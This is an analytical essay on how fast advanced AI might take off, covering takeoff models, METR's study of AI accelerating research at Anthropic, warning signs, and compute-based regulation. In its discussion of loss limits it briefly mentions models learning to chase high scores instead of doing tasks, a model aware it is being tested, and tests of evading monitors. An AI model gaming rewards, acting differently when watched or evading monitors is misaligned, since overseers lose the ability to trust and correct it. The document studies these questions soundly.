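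The hypothesis has worked better as an example of a hidden insight. The problem stayed open for 167 years and was then solved with little public warning, which is how Byrnes expects the brain's algorithm to be found. But the billions that companies spent on language models were enough to prove the hypothesis, even though that was never their main purpose. The proof also does not yet look elegant. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians may still find a short argument inside it. They are also checking a 900-page proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI and whose draft became public hours after Alpöge's announcement.

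People had some warning, but most underestimated it. An internal version of Claude had earlier tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but it raised a lower bound in a closely related question from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Anthropic said it did not expect the same techniques to lead to a proof, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Williams reports that skilled forecasters gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of this one might come in 2050. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was more cautious. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he recalls being asked at dinner the night before whether a proof would take several more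 years, and replying that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

The proof gives no information about how much compute a brain-like algorithm would need, or how many person-years would separate its first success from superintelligence. It also doesn't show that language models can do everything a person can. In June 2026 Byrnes withdrew his earlier suggestion that they would "plateau". He now compares them to chess engines, which keep getting stronger at chess without getting better at other things. Williams raises a similar possibility, that models can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Byrnes's view is therefore compatible with almost any result in mathematics, so it has to be tested outside mathematics. He says he would be wrong if a language model wrote a business plan, founded a company and built it up to $1 billion a year in revenue with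 no human help.

Whether language models can find the brain's algorithm is a separate question. An AI can use Lean to check at once whether a proof is valid, but it has no comparable way to check a theory of the cortex. In *What The AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Means for Science*, the neuroscientist Neuroskeptic (2026) contrasts mathematical proof with fields that depend on evidence and experiments. A learning algorithm is easier to check than a theory of the brain, however, because a computer can run it and measure how well it learns. By Byrnes's estimates, a full training run would cost $13,000, so a company with $1 billion to spend could try about 75,000 candidates. If he is right about compute, the search suits a large laboratory with thousands of AI agents at least as well as it suits a small group.

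Byrnes would answer that knowing what to try is the scarce resource, and that language models will always be worse than people at inventing a new paradigm. He adds that it hardly matters who finds the algorithm, because the dangerous period comes afterwards. That is reasonable for someone working on how to make such a system safe. But who finds it matters more for warning signs, because a large laboratory has more employees, investors and regulators watching it than a small group does.

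Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that needing a new paradigm doesn't make advanced AI distant, and raises the question of how much of a new one is needed. Its list of landmark discoveries includes modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. If the discovery still needed is about as large as one of the later ones, even the low end of Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years could be too long.

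### What would count as early warning

On Byrnes's view, the useful signs come before the new paradigm can compete with language models, and they would appear mainly in specialist papers:

- Neuroscientists begin to agree on what the layers of the cortex compute, and a simulation based on their theory does something of practical value.
- A system develops a grammatical language without any human text. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a sign language in this way. In a 2017 experiment, small AI agents invented symbols with recognisable meanings, but this was a long way from a full language.
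- A single program learns to control an unfamiliar robot within a few hours, as a person can, without engineers first collecting data or building a simulator for it.
- Brain-like algorithms start to earn money in a niche such as robotics, while most AI researchers continue to ignore them.

Some of these signs might appear in projects like Sutton's new company, Oak Lab. Each sign could also be a false alarm, as Lenat's AM was. A government that reacted to every promising toy model would soon lose interest, and Byrnes himself considers it hopeless to regulate people who experiment with small models and publish the results.

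Later signs would be clearer but leave little time to respond. If a system that did not learn by imitating people made a real contribution to AI research, Byrnes would expect superintelligence within two years and perhaps within weeks. Tests of its abilities might mislead people, because a system that keeps learning can fail a test on Monday and work out the answer by Friday. Its developers could slow down to test it more carefully only if they had a large lead and kept the algorithm secret, and he thinks even then they would gain months at best. Rules about large data centres would hardly help, since by then tens of thousands of groups might be able to train such a system. He therefore wants researchers to work out how to test and control brain-like AI while it still looks irrelevant.

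## Language models that do AI research

A takeoff can also be fast without a sudden discovery. Language models improved gradually for years, but once a model can do AI research, it can help build its successor, which may help build the next one faster. Bostrom's crossover, the point where AI supplies most of the effort behind its own improvement, could then happen while the trend still looks ordinary.

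### Davidson's compute-centric model

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, modelled how quickly this might happen. He defined takeoff as the period from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could automate all of them. AI at the 20 percent level could already add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

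The model measures progress in effective compute:

effective compute = software × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Software here means the efficiency of the algorithms. If they become ten times as efficient, each FLOP does the work of ten. Davidson guessed that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible. These are his estimates of how long developers would take to cross that gap:

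| Version of the estimate | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, no help from AI | 8 years |
| Full model, no help from AI | 12 years |
| Full model, AI helps with research and attracts investment | 5 years |
| Median of many random scenarios | 3 years |

In the full model, AI raises the average growth of effective compute from about 2.2-fold to 6.3-fold a year. The median scenario is even shorter, partly because AI research may be easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A tenth of the scenarios take less than ten months, and another tenth take more than twelve years.

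Davidson expected superintelligence less than a year after full automation, because training a system takes far more compute than running it. In an example that Astral Codex Ten quotes, doubling software efficiency is by then 100 times harder and takes 4 million researcher-years. A tenth of the chips that trained the system could run 100 million copies of it. The copies would achieve the doubling in about two weeks if the work divided perfectly, but Davidson allows a month.

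The dates in this forecast now look too late. The model's median year for full automation was 2043, and in its scenario investors recognized AI's potential around 2034. Growth has also been faster than the roughly threefold a year that Davidson's simple calculation assumed. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold. At that pace, developers would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years even without extra help from AI.

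One of Davidson's results also applies to other paradigms. The easier it is to build human-level AI, the faster takeoff should be, because developers will still be using a small share of the world's chips when it starts. They can then make much of the remaining progress by moving more of those chips into one training run, a situation called a training overhang. But Davidson assumes that developers keep improving the existing paradigm and never find a new one.

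### When software progress feeds on itself

Chips take years to make, so the fastest possible takeoff would come from software alone. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. They conclude that if AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, software progress accelerates when r is above 1.

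Each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, they finish it faster than the previous one. Suppose a single AI writes one paper a month, and the first doubling takes two papers. If each doubling then takes three times as many papers as the one before (2, 6, 18), the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In theory, infinitely many doublings would then fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop them at some point.

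In general,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table starts from a first doubling of one month and shows how long each doubling takes, in days.

| r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Time to a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 10 months |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 5 months |
| 1.4 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 17 | 14 | 3.5 months |
| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 2.4 months |

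Even the top row, a 30-fold gain in a year, is not slow. Eth and Davidson compare that gain with the current pace of progress in the best AI systems, including hardware growth, and it would come when AI could already do all the research.

Epoch AI has estimated r for several fields by comparing the growth in efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. Its central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT solvers. These estimates are noisy (the range for image recognition alone is 0.8 to 2.4), but they suggest that the strength of the feedback depends on the paradigm. If the central estimates were correct, a chess engine that could do its own programmers' work would have fizzled, because its r is below 1, while a SAT solver that could do the same would have taken off. Eurisko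 fell below a similar threshold, since each of its useful heuristics led, on average, to fewer than one more.

### The compute bottleneck

The main objection is that researchers need to run experiments, and experiments need chips. Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs, which Forethought applies to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is compute and L is research labour, each relative to today, and α is the weight on compute. The last parameter, ρ, describes how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, progress has a speed limit that no amount of labour can exceed. With α at one half, the limit is 2^(−1/ρ):

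| ρ | Speed with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 0 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

Critics at Epoch AI used −0.4, which comes from a study of American manufacturing. Davidson replies that such studies cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, so nobody knows whether the formula holds when the ratio varies a thousandfold. He also argues that efficient algorithms let experiments use less computing power, so a laboratory can run more of them on the same chips. Over the past decade, algorithms kept improving even though the world had enough chips for fewer and fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs, because those runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This counts against the possible objection that only experiments of that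 size are informative.

This is a good answer to the claim about large experiments. It is less convincing about fixed compute, because the total supply of chips grew enormously over the same decade. Davidson himself gave only a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective compute would grow 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) accounts for both the feedback and the bottleneck. It supposes that a company replaces each researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times the labour. Its median guess is that software progress would at first be 8 times as fast. After that, r has a median of 1.2, and progress slows as software nears its limits.

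Forethought's model gives about a 60 percent chance of more than three years of AI progress happening in one year, and about a 20 percent chance of more than ten. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. These probabilities depend heavily on guesses about how much better software can get, and Forethought advises readers not to trust the exact numbers. The model also leaves out radical changes of paradigm, which Forethought considers the most likely way to get 30 years of progress in one.

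### How much research AI was doing in late 2026

By late 2026 there was direct evidence of how well models do research. In November Kinniment and colleagues added longer, more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. Models were still improving exponentially at some kinds of work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but they did worse at tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

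Anthropic has reported large gains on an internal test in which each new model tries to make training code run faster, a task that is easy to score. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If such gains carry over to real training runs, a laboratory could run more experiments on the same chips, which would weaken the bottleneck objection. It is harder to train models to choose new research directions, because success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

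The best evidence on the overall effect is METR's study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports this as a rise from about 15 to about 29 points a year on a combined benchmark score. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

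METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Those factors could include the one nostalgebraist proposes, that reasoning training reached Anthropic a year late. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis.

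A doubling of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates it in three steps:

1. Capabilities depend on training compute as well as algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast.
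2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that number, or four to nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so by now the figure may be about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain. This is close to the tenfold gain that Cotra compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

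We would learn little about the bottleneck from even a tenfold increase in labour. In the table above, ten times the labour speeds up algorithms by 1.8 to 3.2 times whatever the value of ρ, and Cotra's estimate of two to three times covers nearly all of that range. The rows differ clearly only when labour has grown a hundredfold or more. Cotra's second step also assumes that ρ is 0, so her figure of ten is not evidence for that value.

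### Forecasts after METR's study

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, changed its forecast within a week of METR's study. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a rise in the pace of progress from 1 to 1.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of their scenario. They now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as an AI that a company would rather employ alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously the most bullish of them, had given this a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

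Davidson's 2023 model gives a later date. By one measure, AI was doing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development with only light supervision in August 2026. If that roughly matches the model's starting point of 20 percent, the model's median of 4.3 years for automating the rest of AI research would end in late 2030. The comparison is rough because the two measures differ and Anthropic is only one company. The AI Futures Project's date depends more directly on METR's guess of 80 percent, which outsiders cannot check.

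METR's study convinced Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) that full automation of AI research is much closer than he had thought, but made him only moderately more inclined to expect progress to keep accelerating afterwards. In his view, the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest bottlenecks, but weaker ones may appear later. Some algorithms may also prove useful only in ever larger training runs, which a laboratory cannot do on fixed hardware. And some of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning being unusually productive, not from more research effort. He concludes that progress may or may not keep accelerating after automation, but that automation would make it two to three times as fast even if it did not.

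### Whether AI would find the next paradigm gradually

These forecasts mostly concern better language models. Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more scale, a new paradigm, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI that improves AI. The routes can combine. For example, AI systems that do AI research might discover a new paradigm.

OpenAI's Pachocki considers an avalanche of pretraining advances possible in 2027, but it need not include a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues count even longer memory and learning that continues after training as evolutions of today's systems, and large communities already work on both. A new paradigm might use a completely different architecture or way of learning. Genewein and colleagues think it is nearly impossible to predict when one will arrive or what effects it will have, but suggest that it will probably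 come after the current paradigm stops improving.

If so, automated research would bring the change to a new paradigm sooner by exhausting the remaining improvements to language models. Companies would then have record numbers of chips and automated researchers, and a strong reason to pursue alternatives. Christiano's argument for gradual progress depends on several developers competing for something they know is valuable. Developers have competed little over alternatives to language models, but they would compete heavily at that point, so weak versions of the new paradigm should come before strong ones.

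Warning signs might not come long before superintelligence. With 900 times the labour and a ρ of −0.2, the formula gives research about ten times as fast as today's. At that speed, Byrnes's estimate of 5 to 25 years until a brain-like algorithm would shrink to between six months and two and a half years. His estimate of two years or less from the algorithm's first impressive results to superintelligence would shrink to ten weeks or less. Researchers inside the company would see the same sequence of small improvements, but governments would have a tenth of the time to react.

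This assumes that automated researchers are as good at finding new ideas as at improving old ones, which Byrnes, who sees language models as tools, would deny. According to 新浪网's *DeepMind震撼报告* (2026), Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, suspects that today's systems only recombine concepts that people have already formed. Given the data available before Newton, a modern language model would almost certainly not derive general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as force and curvature. AI might have to learn from the physical world to form new concepts, and that would slow the search for new ideas.

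Incentives are also a problem, because an agent rewarded for benchmark gains will tend to discard an early version of a new paradigm, which will probably score worse than a polished language model. AI could then improve language models very quickly while overlooking the alternative, whose hardware overhang would keep growing. A company could avoid this by having its agents develop many unpromising ideas for longer than the results justify. Whether the next paradigm arrives gradually may therefore depend partly on what companies ask their agents to optimise.

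### Who can see the signs

This path offers more measurable warning signs than a lone discovery would, but most of them are inside companies:

| Sign | Value in 2026 | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research AI does with light supervision | 1% in March, 26% in August (Anthropic) | The company, unless it publishes the figure |
| Pace of benchmark gains, unreleased models included | 1.9 times the earlier pace (Anthropic) | The company and any evaluators it admits |
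| Pace of gains in released models | No clear change in slope | Anyone |
| Speed-up that staff report | About 12-fold (Anthropic) | The company, unless it publishes the figure |

*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) describes the first sign, which comes from a September 2026 paper by more than 20 researchers, including Pachocki and Geoffrey Hinton. This sign is the most direct of the four, but two values are too few to date full automation. A straight line through them reaches 100 percent in about November 2027. An S-shaped curve, which is more common for a new technology, passes 90 percent around the start of 2027.

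Other measures are hard to interpret. AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that Anthropic approved by May 2026, and each engineer contributed eight times as much code as before. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Surveys have a similar weakness, and METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small one of staff. Research could also speed up a great deal before AI automates all of it, as METR pointed out, so a government that waited for full automation would miss that earlier stage.

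Outsiders who tracked only released models would also have missed the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that these models' scores are consistent with a one-time jump and no change in the rate of improvement. The faster rate is clear only when unreleased models are included.

Companies can also describe the same evidence differently in public and in private. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that the overall figure exceeded 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has plausibly doubled progress. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may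 imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

None of these signs would necessarily reveal a new paradigm. If a company's agents found one, its early versions would not raise benchmark scores or change the share of research that AI does. The first clue would probably be a change in which experiments the agents ran, which only someone with access to the company's internal records could notice.

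## Compute as the thing governments can see and limit

Governments rarely have access to a company's experiment records, but they can find its data centres and count its chips. The main laws on advanced AI therefore use compute as a stand-in for ability. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute suitable:

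- It is detectable, because a large training run needs thousands of specialised chips in a building that uses a great deal of power.
- It is excludable. A supplier can refuse to sell somebody a chip, but it is much harder to stop people copying data, algorithms or trained models.
- It is quantifiable, so a developer can report a number and an inspector can check it.
- It has a concentrated supply chain. A few companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the circuits, so a government with influence over one of these steps can affect buyers everywhere.

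These properties help regulators only while the leading kind of AI needs a lot of scarce chips.

### A training run seen from outside

Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Suppose that a training run achieves 40 percent of this, that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of servers and cooling, and that renting one costs $2 an hour. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours. To finish in 100 days, a developer would need the following:

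| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chips | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 29 | 0.04 MW | $140,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 MW | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 41 MW | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 410 MW | $1.4 billion |

A power company would know about the 10²⁶ site long before the run began, because the site would need a connection built to supply 41 megawatts, about what 34,000 American homes use on average. The water supplier might notice too. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites an estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre consumes 725,000 litres a day on site, which scales to about 300,000 litres a day for this one. Satellite images would show the halls, cooling units and backup generators, and repeated images would show how fast the site was growing.

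None of these observers could tell whether the chips were training a model, answering customers' questions or doing something unrelated to AI. Size is also a weak clue. With eight chips per server, the 10²⁶ run needs about 3,600 servers, fewer than the roughly 5,000 at which analysts start calling a data centre "hyperscale", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*. The 10²⁵ run needs only about 360, so its developer would look like an ordinary business customer. A developer could also halve the number of chips by training for 200 days.

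Some governments already collect data on large data centres. Data centres in the EU have had to report their energy performance since September 2024, according to the law firm HWG LLP (2024). NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, has drafted rules that would require large computing sites to register (Steptoe, *NERC releases proposed registration requirements for computational load customers*). These measures are meant to save energy and protect the grid, so the records would help a regulator find large sites but not find out what AI models are trained there.

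### The rules built on compute

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025), the Act presumes that a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP also carries systemic risk. The provider then has two weeks to notify the Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must test the model, assess and reduce risks including loss of control over the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as carrying systemic risk if it finds the model capable enough.

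The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The evaluation unit had 36 staff that summer, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Other parts of the Act, which the EU amended in 2026, take full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

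California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP of training, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer that releases a model above the threshold must publish a report on it. The developer must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold.

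Neither the European nor the Californian threshold caps how much compute a developer may use. The US rule of November 2026 is stricter because it requires a licence in advance. Exporters need one to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one.

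Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. At 40 percent of peak speed, 760 chips would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. The rule therefore makes it impractical to train frontier models on rented chips without a licence, but it doesn't restrict small projects.

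The rule closed a large gap. Since 2009 the Commerce Department had held that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. A Chinese company could therefore rent, in a third country, chips that it could not buy. The rule took effect on 19 November. Data centres that already provide more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The department is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

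Chips are also harder to withhold in practice than in principle. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, that is about a million H100s, or 37 times as many as the 10²⁶ run in the table needs.

### How better methods weaken the thresholds

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and often much less (机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). He said outsiders tended to overestimate the figure because they could follow Anthropic's chip contracts but did not know how the company divided its chips between training runs, experiments and customers. SB 53 requires release reports only for models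 above its threshold, so some of the most capable models in the world may not legally need one. Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP since June.

Kaplan attributes this mainly to better algorithms. If they cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁵ in just over two years. Legislators could keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would cover more developers each time. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only about $1.4 million, so a threshold that low would require universities and small companies to file the same reports as OpenAI.

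Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run. He adds that compute is still perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A regulator could therefore still learn a lot from how many chips a company has in total, even if they learn little from the size of its largest run.

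Training thresholds also don't count the compute a model uses when it runs. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the European threshold, and then lets it reason for 30 times as long before each answer. The model may become much more capable, but its training compute stays the same. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) pointed out that most new laws assumed progress would come from larger pretraining runs, which had given regulators some transparency and predictability. Regulators have less of both when models improve by reasoning longer at run time.

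The US chip rule handles this change better, because a chip counts towards the limit whether it trains models or runs them. But more efficient models and software let the same chips do more work every year. If the work each chip can do tripled annually, 760 chips would do as much a year from now as about 2,300 do today.

Both laws count reinforcement learning towards the total, but a fairly small amount can add a lot of ability. This matters most when one company improves another's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. If an open model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, another company could spend almost $14 million on reinforcement learning without exceeding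 that threshold.

### Shared limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 would replace compute with a measure closer to ability. When he published OpenAI's loss figures, he called for "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning. A better algorithm lowers loss even if compute stays the same, so this limit would reflect progress that a compute threshold misses. Loss also summarises broad ability in one number, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

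Kaplan, at Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and a better guide to ability than training compute, but he objects to relying on a loss limit. His most direct evidence is that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, compared with 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3.

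Developers could also make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing. They could change the final stage of training, add a second training objective or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Reinforcement learning might still produce an equally good product, and customers don't pay for low loss. To lower a benchmark score, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it, and auditors would be more likely to catch that lie than an inflated loss.

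Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be less safe. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing the task as intended. He compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. On an automated test of misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, scores fell from 3.19 for the model with the smallest base to 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67 for those with successively larger bases.

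Kaplan concedes that this is weak evidence, because the model with the best score also showed the most awareness that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, because it found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their average loss per token. If one model scores 0.90, an equally good model that divides the same text into 30 percent more tokens will score 0.69, within the range where OpenAI expects new transformative abilities. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would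 still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of their training data.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Kaplan would rather combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wanted measurements other than loss, so they disagree mainly about how much weight to give loss. Both plans are voluntary so far.

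A pause at any agreed limit could also build up an overhang. While companies wait, they can keep buying chips and, as Lorica notes, look for better ways to train. When they raise the limit, the next model may improve as much as several models would have without the pause.

### What regulators could observe under each paradigm

All these rules assume a system trained on a large number of chips, and a limit on loss also assumes that the system predicts text. The table shows how the rules would apply to other kinds of AI.

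| Paradigm | What outsiders could see | Training thresholds | US chip rule | Limit on text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Data centres and chip orders | Apply, though many leading models are below 10²⁶ | Applies | Applies, but misses reinforcement learning |
| Self-play agents | Data centres, and robots if they learn physically | Apply only if the agent counts as general | Applies | No text loss |
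| Symbolic systems | Payroll, unless AI writes the rules | Usually no training run | Rarely relevant | No text loss |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning plants and data storage | No training run | Applies to running the emulation | No text loss |
| Brain-like algorithm | A few chips and some specialist papers | Far below all of them | Far below the limit | Probably no text loss |

Self-play agents are the closest to language models, since their developers also need large clusters. But according to the law firm Freshfields, a narrow model is not general-purpose under the AI Act even if it exceeds the compute criterion, so a program like AlphaZero would be exempt no matter how many chips it used. If an agent acquired general skills halfway through a training run, its legal status might change then, and only its developer would know. California's definition has a similar gap, because it covers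 models trained on a broad set of data, and a company could argue that an agent that learns from its own games was not trained on one.

Machine-written symbolic systems could stay below every threshold. Anthropic's agents wrote about six billion tokens to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem. Even with a trillion active parameters, a model would need about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP to generate that many tokens, which is 0.012 percent of California's threshold and 0.12 percent of the EU's. Neither law would count this compute, because it is not used for training. The large staff that a hand-written system needs would be easier to spot, but no AI law requires a company to report how many people it employs.

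An emulation is copied from a brain, so it has no training run to measure. Running one at 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 2,500 H100s at 40 percent of peak speed, more than three times the limit in the US chip rule. Regulators would get an earlier warning from scanning, because imaging a human brain would take thousands of electron microscopes and storage for the images. A government could license those microscopes much as it now licenses chips.

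A compact brain-like algorithm would give governments the least to observe. If Byrnes is right about how much compute it needs, six H100s could train it in 100 days on about eight kilowatts, roughly what a home charger for an electric car draws. The run would use 1/500 of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk and 1/5,000 of the threshold in SB 53. It would also fall below the 10²³ FLOP at which the Commission normally starts to treat a model as general-purpose.

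### Restricting the research itself

Some people have concluded that governments should restrict algorithmic research as well as chips. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft international agreement that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. The agreement would also restrict research that makes training more efficient, because better algorithms would otherwise soon make the compute limits useless.

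Even these limits might not stop a compact algorithm. A group with exactly 16 H100s would not have to register them, and at 40 percent of peak speed it could finish Byrnes's run in 36 days. Stopping such a group would depend mostly on the restriction on research, which is the hardest part to enforce because inspectors would have to watch what researchers read, write and discuss, rather than count chips.

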